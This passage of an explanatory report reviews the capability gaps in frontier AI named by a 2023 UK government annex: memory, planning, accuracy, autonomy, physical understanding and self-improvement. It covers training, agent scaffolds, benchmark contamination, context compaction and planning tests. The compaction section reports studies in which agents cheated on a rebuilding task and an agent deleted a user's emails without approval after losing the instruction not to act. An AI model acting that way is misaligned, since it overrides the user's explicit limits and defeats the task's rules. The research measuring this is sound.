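# What frontier AI systems lacked in 2023 and still lack: memory, planning, accuracy, autonomy, physical understanding and self-improvement

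## The 2023 list of missing capabilities and how AI systems are built

Frontier AI means the most advanced general-purpose AI models of the day. These models write and translate text, answer questions, program computers and interpret images, and most people use them through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The term came into wide use in 2023, when governments and companies wanted a name for the models that were improving fastest and whose risks they understood least.

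In October of that year, shortly before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, set out what those models still lacked. The result was the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The office had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September, among them university researchers and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build such models. Future systems, it concluded, would need six things "to be more generally capable, and fully meet the definition of Frontier AI":

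1. better memory
2. better planning and reasoning
3. better accuracy
4. more autonomy (for instance, prompting themselves) and more agency
5. a better understanding of the physical world
6. some ability to improve themselves after release

Autonomy here means acting or deciding without direct human oversight. Agency means carrying out many steps in sequence towards a high-level goal. A thermostat, for example, has a little autonomy but hardly any agency.

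The fourth item, autonomy, depends a good deal on the three before it. Elsewhere in the same paper, the UK government wrote that truly autonomous agents would need improved accuracy, better planning, a working memory and the ability to correct their own mistakes. The list also sets no thresholds for improvement "relative to today's models", so a system only slightly better than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would qualify.

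The office wrote that most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require these capabilities. Its glossary defines AGI as a machine's ability to perform at human level or above across most cognitive tasks. This does not imply that a system with all six capabilities would be AGI.

### A definition that the models of 2023 already met

The phrase "fully meet the definition" is odd. The UK government's introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit*, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. The best models of October 2023 met this definition whatever they lacked, because they were themselves the most advanced. The government clearly thought so too, since its discussion paper *Frontier AI*, which includes the annex, gives as examples the models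 behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, then Google's chatbot.

The annex may reflect an older definition. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, their announcement defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the capabilities of the most advanced existing models (Anthropic, 2023). No existing model meets that definition. Read literally, it would have excluded the founders, because members had to deploy frontier models. The current definition, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, is looser and covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. But neither definition justifies the annex, because a model could have exceeded GPT-4 by writing somewhat better prose and code, without a better memory or grasp of physics.

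*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) takes a third approach, defining frontier models as those suspected, with good reason, of having capabilities that could severely threaten public safety. By this definition, the six items matter only as far as they make a model dangerous, which isn't the annex's point either.

The remaining clause is "a wide variety of tasks". The models of 2023 could already do many things, so the list of six missing capabilities makes sense only if the clause is read strictly, to include tasks that take weeks, depend on what happened last month, or involve objects with weight and size. On that reading, though, "frontier" means almost the same as "general". The annex's glossary explains cognitive tasks as combinations of memory, planning, reasoning, learning and a few other things, which include much of that list.

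"Frontier" describes a system's rank at a given date, while "general" describes its breadth. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and no longer is, though it has not got any worse. A general system would stay general even after a better one overtook it. The six missing capabilities are limits on generality. The UK government doubted that a focus on AGI was productive, because a model could far surpass people at some tasks, lag at others, and still be disruptive or dangerous. That is a good reason to examine the capabilities one at a time.

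### How developers make a model, and what turns it into an agent

Most of the gaps result from how these systems work. A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. It does this using layers of simple units loosely inspired by neurons. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that represents the connection's strength. What a model learns in training is stored in these weights.

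Pre-training sets them. The training software runs through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that really followed, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable next time. The usual measure of error is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61. Once training has raised the probability to 0.6, the loss is 0.51. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The formula contains no term for truth. It rewards predicting what people wrote, which is often true and sometimes isn't.

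This stage produces a base model, which continues text and may well continue a question with another question. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, makes it answer instead. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. This kind of training has helped produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

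The balance between these stages has shifted since the list of six was written in 2023. The UK government wrote that year that models learned most of their core capabilities in pre-training, which also used the vast majority of the computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation when models are used.

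The weights normally stay fixed after release, so the model uses the same ones for every user's request. The context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once, varies. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached, up to a maximum number of tokens. Information that is in neither the weights nor the window doesn't affect the answer.

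A model by itself only emits text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies tools and a loop. The scaffold prompts the model for a plan and scans its output for commands, such as a web search, written in an agreed format. It runs each command, pastes the result into the context window and calls the model again, until the output signals that the job is finished. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Products are usually combinations too. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and filters.

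### One request, followed through the machine

Suppose someone types: "Book me the same train to Edinburgh as last time, for Friday morning. I'm bringing a cello."

The software cuts the sentences into tokens and places them in the context window after the developer's instructions. The first difficulty is the phrase "last time", which exposes the memory gap. The earlier booking happened after training, so the weights contain no record of it, and that conversation has ended, so it isn't in the window either. Unless the scaffold saved a note about the trip and now retrieves it, the model can't know what was booked.

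Next the model writes a plan, which is where the gap in planning and reasoning appears. In a sensible plan, the model looks up the old booking, then checks the timetable and the luggage rules, and pays last. A plan in which it pays before checking the luggage rules can read just as smoothly, and the difference only shows when someone works through what each step would lead to.

The scaffold runs a timetable search, which returns no results. The window now contains a question about a Friday train but no answer. A time such as 09:14 is still a likely continuation, because in ordinary text questions about trains tend to be followed by times. The accuracy gap is that the model can then give the user an invented departure as confidently as a real one.

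The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a pop-up as an example of an obstacle that can derail an agent's whole task. Suppose an advertisement covers the "continue" button on a booking site. A person would close it without thinking, but an agent might stall, click repeatedly without making progress or hand the job back. These failures are examples of the gap in autonomy and agency.

The cello is about as tall as a child, fragile, and a poor fit for an overhead rack. The model may give good advice about it, because plenty of text describes cellos and trains. The gap in physical understanding concerns whether the model can also work out how an odd-shaped case would fit in an unfamiliar carriage, which depends on how well its training has captured size, shape and weight.

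Finally, the user complains that the seat was in a noisy carriage, and the agent apologises and changes it. The complaint stays in the context window until the session ends, but the model's weights don't change. A scaffold can save "prefers the quiet coach" as a note, which helps with this user's seats. It doesn't make the agent better at booking trains in the way a month of practice would improve a new assistant. This is part of the last gap, self-improvement. The UK government also counted AI that produces training data for other models, or gives them feedback during reinforcement learning, as self-improvement. A single train booking wouldn't show whether a system can do this.

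Engineers can patch some of these faults within days by changing the scaffold, for example by adding a notebook file or a rule to make payments last. Other faults come from the model's weights, and engineers can't fix them until the next round of training.

### Why a test score can mislead

Most evidence about the gaps comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. The UK government warned in 2023 that a model's training data might include test questions without anyone noticing, which would inflate its results.

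OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) openly describes a case of this. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three models from different companies for signs that they had already seen the problems. All three could reproduce the original human repair, or exact wording from the problem, for some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identifying number.

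The tests were also flawed. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, and they found 59.4% to be materially flawed. One hidden test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. The audited problems were the hard ones, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, but the flawed problems, about 82 of them, still make up 16% of the 500. A model that solved everything except these would score roughly 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case with the help of details from the software's published release notes. With scores this close to 84%, a model could gain another point most easily by having already seen the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark.

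Benchmarks also wear out without any leak, simply because models get good at them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the scores of the best models sit near the highest level yet observed and no longer differ by more than chance would produce. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, divide it by its standard error, and convert the result *R* into an index between 0 and 1:

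$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. The count is much less reliable than the ranking of the benchmarks because it depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it using the square root of a test's number of questions instead of the real number. For a test of 400 questions with a top score of 92% and a fifth score of 88%, their method gives an index of 0.84, which they class as high. Using the real number of questions gives 0.03, which they class as low. Their own check found that this choice has little effect on the ranking (a correlation of 0.92) but leaves only 18% of the benchmarks in the same class. They also found that keeping the test questions private made little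 difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to be conclusive.

A saturated test can still be a good one. If it measures the ability in its title, saturation means that models have acquired that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language model benchmarks and examines the benchmarks' construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. When construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

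A common reason for low validity is that test designers prefer tasks a program can mark, such as those with a single right answer or a suite of software tests. Real work seldom comes in that form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into fixing its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. An automatic marker would have passed the code. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it is also easiest to run on tasks that a program can mark. Developers therefore train most on the kind of task that benchmarks contain, and benchmark scores can rise faster than ability on other tasks.

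The six capabilities differ in how easily they can be tested. A computer can check the answer to a logic puzzle or a factual question in a moment. It takes much longer, and usually requires a person's judgment, to find out whether an agent could look after a client's affairs for a year or would get better at a job by doing it.

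## Memory within a task and between tasks

Memory is the first item on the 2023 list. A model on its own keeps nothing from one session to the next. Engineers have worked on this by making the context window much larger and by building stores outside the model, from which a scaffold copies text back into the window. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) concludes that memory in current systems is still largely external to the model.

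### How a model uses earlier tokens

Attention is the mechanism that connects tokens to each other. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, a token's query describes the information that would help at that point in the text, its key describes the information it can supply, and its value is that information. In "The cello didn't fit in the rack because it was too long", the query for "it" should match the key for "cello" well and the key for "because" badly.

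To score a match, the model multiplies the query *q* and the key *k* number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the square root of the lists' length *d*. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the values *v*:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

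Suppose one useful token scores 6 and 100 irrelevant tokens score 0. The useful token gets 80% of the attention. Among 100,000 irrelevant tokens, it gets only 0.4% and would need a score of about 13 to get back to 80%. Real models run many copies of this mechanism in parallel, called heads, and learn larger gaps between scores in training. But this dilution may be one reason why a model can overlook a relevant sentence in a long text.

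The model's attention mechanism compares each token with every token before it, which makes about *n*²/2 comparisons for a text of *n* tokens. That is about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million. Doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons, and in 2023 the UK government identified this quadratic growth as a possible limit on very large prompts. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the length, so attention accounts for little of the total for a short question but much of it for a very long document.

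Memory on the chip is a separate cost. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the software keeps them in a key-value cache, whose size is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

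The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. For an open model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2-byte numbers, one token takes up 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens take up about 330 GB, more than four times the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache.

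Prices follow a similar pattern. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of new input and $1 per million tokens of cached input (*GPT-6 Astra* price list). Both rates double for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so a 900,000-token prompt costs $18 if it is new and $1.80 if it is already cached.

### How well models use a long window

According to the UK government, GPT-4 could take in about 24,000 words in 2023, and Claude about 75,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. At about three words to four tokens, the maximum input is about 690,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace* and about 29 times GPT-4's 2023 limit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a context window of a million tokens.

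A model may accept a text but use it poorly. The 2023 paper also reported that accuracy could fall with very long prompts, particularly when the important information was in the middle. Researchers came to call this problem "lost in the middle".

Two current tests measure how much of the problem remains. MRCR hides eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation, such as requests for poems on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the fifth. GraphWalks fills the model's context window with a list of links between points. In its harder task, the model has to find all the points a certain number of links away from a given point. The MRCR scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, and the GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's technical report on its models, as quoted by the website Agentpedia.

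| Test | Model | Shorter text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3 (512,000–1 million) |
| MRCR v2, eight requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8 (512,000–1 million) |
| GraphWalks, following links | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000 tokens) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, following links | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000 tokens) | 68.1 (1 million) |

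The best model has nearly closed the gap in looking things up, but following a chain through the context window is harder. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on an easier GraphWalks task, which only asks for the points that link directly to a given one, and 79.4 on the harder task. The length was the same, so the drop comes from having to combine many entries.

Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy in much shorter histories. In *MemDerive*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote ten fictional histories of business travel, shopping and university courses, each with about 470 events, and asked questions whose answers depend on several events together. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 80% correctly when it had the whole history and 96% when it had only the relevant events. On a sample of the questions, a medium amount of reasoning raised the whole-history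 score from 80% to 93%. The model could therefore answer most of the questions it had missed, but it needed to reason through the text to do so.

### Retrieval from a store

A million-token window is still too small for years of emails or a large company's files. Retrieval systems keep such material outside the window, split it into passages and index them. When a question arrives, the system ranks the passages by how well they match it and pastes the best few into the window. Some systems match on shared words, giving rare words more weight. Others convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In products such as Mem0, a model first extracts facts from each conversation and stores those.

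Retrieval works well when one passage contains the answer. An agent looking for "the same train to Edinburgh as last time" can find the old booking by searching for "Edinburgh". But retrieval misses connections between passages that don't resemble the question.

In one *MemDerive* case, for example, the question is how many of Vera's business trips go outside her home country. One record places Vera in the city of Ashfell, another places Ashfell in the country of Corvia, and others list hotel bookings in various towns. None gives the number of foreign trips. The full version of the question depends on 44 events, and the only records that contain the word "abroad" are irrelevant, such as a chat message that Vera is abroad more than at her desk.

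Gao and colleagues tested four memory systems, including Mem0, and passed what each retrieved to GPT-5.6 Sol. The systems got between 30% and 48% of the questions right, while a plain keyword search of the original records got 58%. The memory systems scored between 73% and 93% on questions that required only one event, but between 15% and 27% on those that required ten or more.

Some failures came from extracting facts in advance. When queried directly for the rules in the histories, Mem0 returned only 17% of them, compared with 92% for keyword search. More often, the memory systems failed to gather all the pieces an answer needed. In 61% to 85% of their wrong answers, the system could supply at least one missing piece when queried for that piece alone. Querying for the pieces separately and rebuilding the answer from them raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, so an agent that breaks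 its question into parts before searching should do much better.

For a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 96% when it had the right events, finding those events is a larger problem than using them. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to conclude the opposite. When the systems it tested failed, the evidence had been retrievable about ten times more often than it had been missing, so the paper attributes the failures to the use of evidence rather than to retrieval. But each question concerned a single fact about a user, which is easy to find, and most of the systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write the answers.

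### Notes the model writes for itself

An agent can also keep notes between sessions. The scaffold gives the model a tool for writing files, then loads those files into the context window at the start of the next session.

How much this helps depends on the model. Anthropic had two of its models play *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which players usually lose and start again, so lessons from one attempt help in the next. Access to a file of notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved the earlier Claude Opus 4.8's.

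A model has to write notes before it knows what will matter, so it may record that a repair failed and leave out why. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an optional feature that carries a user's preferences, working habits and known pitfalls from one session to the next. OpenAI's *Memories* documentation advises keeping any rule that must always apply in a separate project file rather than relying on these memories alone.

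### Compaction

Long tasks can fill even a million-token window. Most scaffolds then use compaction. When the window is about 90% to 95% full, the scaffold has the model summarise its work so far, discards the old contents and continues from the summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that this removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, and that the model may keep different information each time.

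*KVMem* (2026) contains a short argument that some loss is unavoidable. Let *C*(*H*) be the summary of a history *H*. If summarising loses information, there are two different histories with the same summary:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2$$

Suppose two task histories are compacted to the same summary and differ only in whether the user asked for a seat near the door. An agent working from that summary can't reliably choose the right seat in both cases. It can avoid this only by knowing, when it writes the summary, what later steps will need. The argument shows that information will be lost, but not how much of it will matter.

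In an extreme test for *Facts as First Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) compressed 2,000 facts about medicines into a summary of about 3,000 characters. Claude then answered 40% of the questions about them correctly and, encouragingly, reported that it no longer had the rest instead of inventing answers. The test had only 20 questions, and a summary that kept 40% of the facts would have fewer than four characters for each, so some of the correct answers probably came from what Claude already knew about medicines.

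Results are better on realistic work, at least as measured by benchmark scores. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as reproducing the results of a research paper or rebuilding a program without its source code. They triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the OpenAI models compacted their history 15 to 28 times per run on average. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research paper tasks fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold.

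Meanwhile, the summaries were losing the task's rules. The program-building task had three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no program that merely wraps or derives from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the agents were instructed to include constraints to keep. Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, so some of the increase over a run may reflect which models compacted most often. The scores held up because the agent could reread its unfinished program from disk, whereas the rules were only in the context window.

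An agent that loses a rule during compaction doesn't always go on to break it. The agents that cheated in these runs had started before the first compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of harm. The researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails for deletion, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, prompted only to carry on, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13, so forgetting explains much of the problem but not all.

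Across a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of such instructions survived. That figure is probably too low for the best agents, because most of the models that wrote the summaries were small, and the researchers typically inserted each instruction once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next compaction. The summaries, written to help the agent continue, dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

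A fairly simple fix is to have a separate step collect the user's constraints and attach them to every summary. When Wang and colleagues did this, more than 90% of the constraints survived.

Codex now combines several of these methods. With GPT-6 Astra, it can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. It can also search earlier windows for details it never wrote down, such as a requirement or a test result. OpenAI launched this as an experimental setting and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

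The old text is then still available, but the agent has to detect that something is missing and search for it in the right words. Salle and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which the scaffold saved the full history to a file before each compaction and included its location in the summary. On the research papers, this made little difference to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Those models were older, and most of what they needed for the tasks was on disk anyway, so Astra may well benefit more from its archive.

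### Memory across sessions

The best-known test of memory between conversations is LongMemEval, from 2025. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), it tests whether a system can find facts, combine information from different sessions, reason about time, handle updates and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. The benchmark's standard histories are about 115,000 tokens long.

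That much text was a lot in 2023 and now fills about a ninth of a large context window. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65.6% with the best memory system and 66.6% with the whole history in its window. The result also depends heavily on the model that writes the answers. Mem0 scored 59.4% in that comparison, but 84% when Gao and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different marking procedure.

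*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses histories too long for any current model's context window. The largest contain 115 million tokens, recorded while web agents worked through about 500 tasks on sites such as an online shop and an office help desk. The 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know, such as which steps a form requires or which quirk of a site keeps causing errors. Leading models that hadn't seen the histories answered at most 14% correctly.

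The strongest conventional retrieval system reached 48.5%. Codex searched the records as files and reached 69.3%, but took about three minutes per question. With added guides and scripts, a coding agent reached 72.5% in about two-thirds of that time. An agent can follow one search with another, which probably explains much of its lead over a system that retrieves passages in a fixed way.

Even with the right records, a system could still answer incorrectly. In a preliminary test, Wu and colleagues gave Codex only the sessions that contained the answers. It got 90% of the questions right overall but 52% of those about local quirks, which required it to read a record of someone else's attempt and work out what had gone wrong.

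### Facts that change

A memory store that only grows will eventually contain outdated facts. MemoryAgentBench, another benchmark, tests among other things whether a system discards them, but its scores are hard to interpret. Part of the test supplies facts that contradict the real world and requires answers that follow them. *CMI-Mem* (2026) points out that a model may retrieve a supplied fact but answer from what it learned in training because the two conflict. The test counts that answer as a failure, even though the memory worked.

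*MemDerive* avoids this by using fictional places and people. Gao and colleagues tracked 132 questions as the histories grew and checked whether correct answers stayed correct. The memory systems picked up a change 82.4% of the time when a new record stated the new answer, and 41.1% of the time when the answer had to be inferred. In Vera's case, the later record shows a cancelled hotel in Halewick, which is abroad, and a new booking in Corby, in her own country. The number of foreign trips drops from three to two, but the record mentions only hotels. The percentages are rough because they rest on about a hundred changes, but the gap between them is wide.

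Everyday assistants will constantly be told one new fact that makes others in their notes out of date. Someone who moves from Leeds to York may tell the agent only the new address, but the departure station, the fare and the time needed to reach the platform in its notes are then wrong too. *When Does Memory Help?* presents MERIT, a benchmark that tests whether agents account for such knock-on changes. The agent has to carry out a task with tools and passes only if the final state is right, so using an old value counts as a mistake even if the agent could have stated the new one.

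Questions about how a fact has changed over time are even harder. Long and colleagues asked about the same facts at eight points in a growing history. Gemini 3 Flash, with the whole history in its context window, correctly gave a fact's current state 66% of the time at the first two points and 40% at the last two. Its accuracy on questions about how the fact had changed fell from 32% to 11%. None of the systems tested, all of which used small or older models, scored above 20% on these questions by the end.

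## Planning and reasoning

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Reasoning is broader and includes any chain of steps from given facts to a conclusion. Planning requires reasoning to work out what each action would change. Researchers mostly study planning in miniature worlds with fixed rules, because a program can then check every step.

The best-known small planning problem is Blocksworld. A robot hand holds one block at a time and can only take a block that has nothing on top of it. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block, or unstack it. In one example, block C sits on block A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

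1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The goal has two parts, and completing them one at a time causes problems in either order. Someone who starts by putting A on B has to move C off A first, and then has to lift A off B again to put B on C. Someone who starts by putting B on C traps A underneath, because C is still on A. A planner has to consider how each step affects later ones.

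Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, five in 501, and ten in about 59 million. Classical planning programs search through such possibilities systematically, using an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. One old estimate, calculated as if actions never undid anything, works well. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.93 between this estimate and the length of the shortest plan. A language model has no such search built in and writes a plan one token at a time.

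### The same puzzle in other words

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems. The researchers then changed the vocabulary without changing the puzzle. In this version, Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The six-step plan above becomes feast, succumb, attack, overcome, attack, overcome, and its goal is that A craves B and B craves C. The prompt still explains the rules, so a classical planner solves the new version exactly as it solved the old one. GPT-4 solved one problem out of 600 in this version, and none when the names were random strings.

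GPT-4 did slightly better in *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark built on the same puzzles, solving 26 and 12 out of 600. *PlanBench* attributes GPT-4's earlier successes to pattern matching. The model had probably learned what Blocksworld solutions look like, and with the new words the problems no longer looked familiar. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) has more direct evidence. A model trained to write plans got every renamed problem wrong, and it tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions instead of the renamed ones.

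Misleading names would slow people down too, so a drop in performance shows only that a model relies on the meanings of words. If performance falls to almost nothing, that suggests the model had little else to rely on.

The first reasoning models planned better than earlier models. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block-stacking problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones and 37.3% of those with random names, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), but it was very expensive to run. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), an o1 model solved 247 of 600 renamed problems at about 82 seconds each, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 at about a quarter of a second each.

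Those problems had at most five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used up to 477 blocks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a study they have since extended to newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including warehouse-style puzzles, elevators and deliveries, and had a program validate every plan. The models had no tools, and the classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

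| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's overall lead comes from domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack, a sandwich-making task, where Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, which involves managing several vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Someone who picked the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved at least 253 tasks. Classical planners are also clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and they run on a single processor core.

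The right-hand column matters more for the argument about pattern matching. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, despite the random names, so it could have been recalling familiar solutions. But with the random names it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains (97, down from 104) and also seven fewer in the four it never recognised (134, down from 141). If recall explained its success, its score should have fallen much more in the domains it didn't recognise.

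Some models still have this weakness. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues reported that the language model they tested produced valid plans for 67.5% of Blocksworld problems when they used the usual names, and for 40% when all the names were replaced. The problems could all be solved in 12 steps or fewer. The model never declined to answer, but with the names replaced it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow at that point.

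### Training on answers that a program can check

Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably comes from training specifically for reasoning. Developers do this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The training software gives the model a problem, such as an equation with a known answer or a program to write.
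2. The model writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning. They differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
3. A checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a planning problem, it would carry out the plan and test whether every action was allowed and the goal was reached.
4. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.

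The size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, attempt *i* with score *r* gets the credit

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the group and *σ* its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, nothing distinguishes them and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same is true if all eight succeed. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

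A model can learn to reason without being shown how. In a block puzzle, its attempts succeed more often when it writes down where each block is, notices an illegal move and backs up, so training strengthens those habits. But checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish good reasoning from lucky reasoning. If a model makes two errors that cancel out, it still gets full credit, and training makes both errors a little more likely.

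### More computation at answer time

A model does about the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. If it has to answer at once, the first token of its answer comes from a single pass through its layers. Writing out its reasoning first gives it more passes and lets it keep intermediate results in the context window. A model that has written "C is now on the table, A is clear" doesn't have to work this out again.

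Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. This extra computation didn't fully make up for the loss of meaningful names.

Another way to spend computation is to make many attempts. If each has a probability *p* of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* is right is

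$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 20 independent attempts will include a right answer 88% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

The system then has to select the right attempt. If a program can check answers, this is easy and the system can reach the full 88%. Without such a program, the system can choose the most common answer, which works when the right answer appears more often than any single wrong one. If 10% of the attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, voting picks the wrong answer, and more attempts make this more certain. A model can also grade the attempts itself, but the result then depends on how well it recognises a good answer.

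Many systems combine these methods in a loop in which the model proposes an answer, gets feedback on what failed and tries again. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the top systems in a 2025 visual puzzle contest worked this way.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

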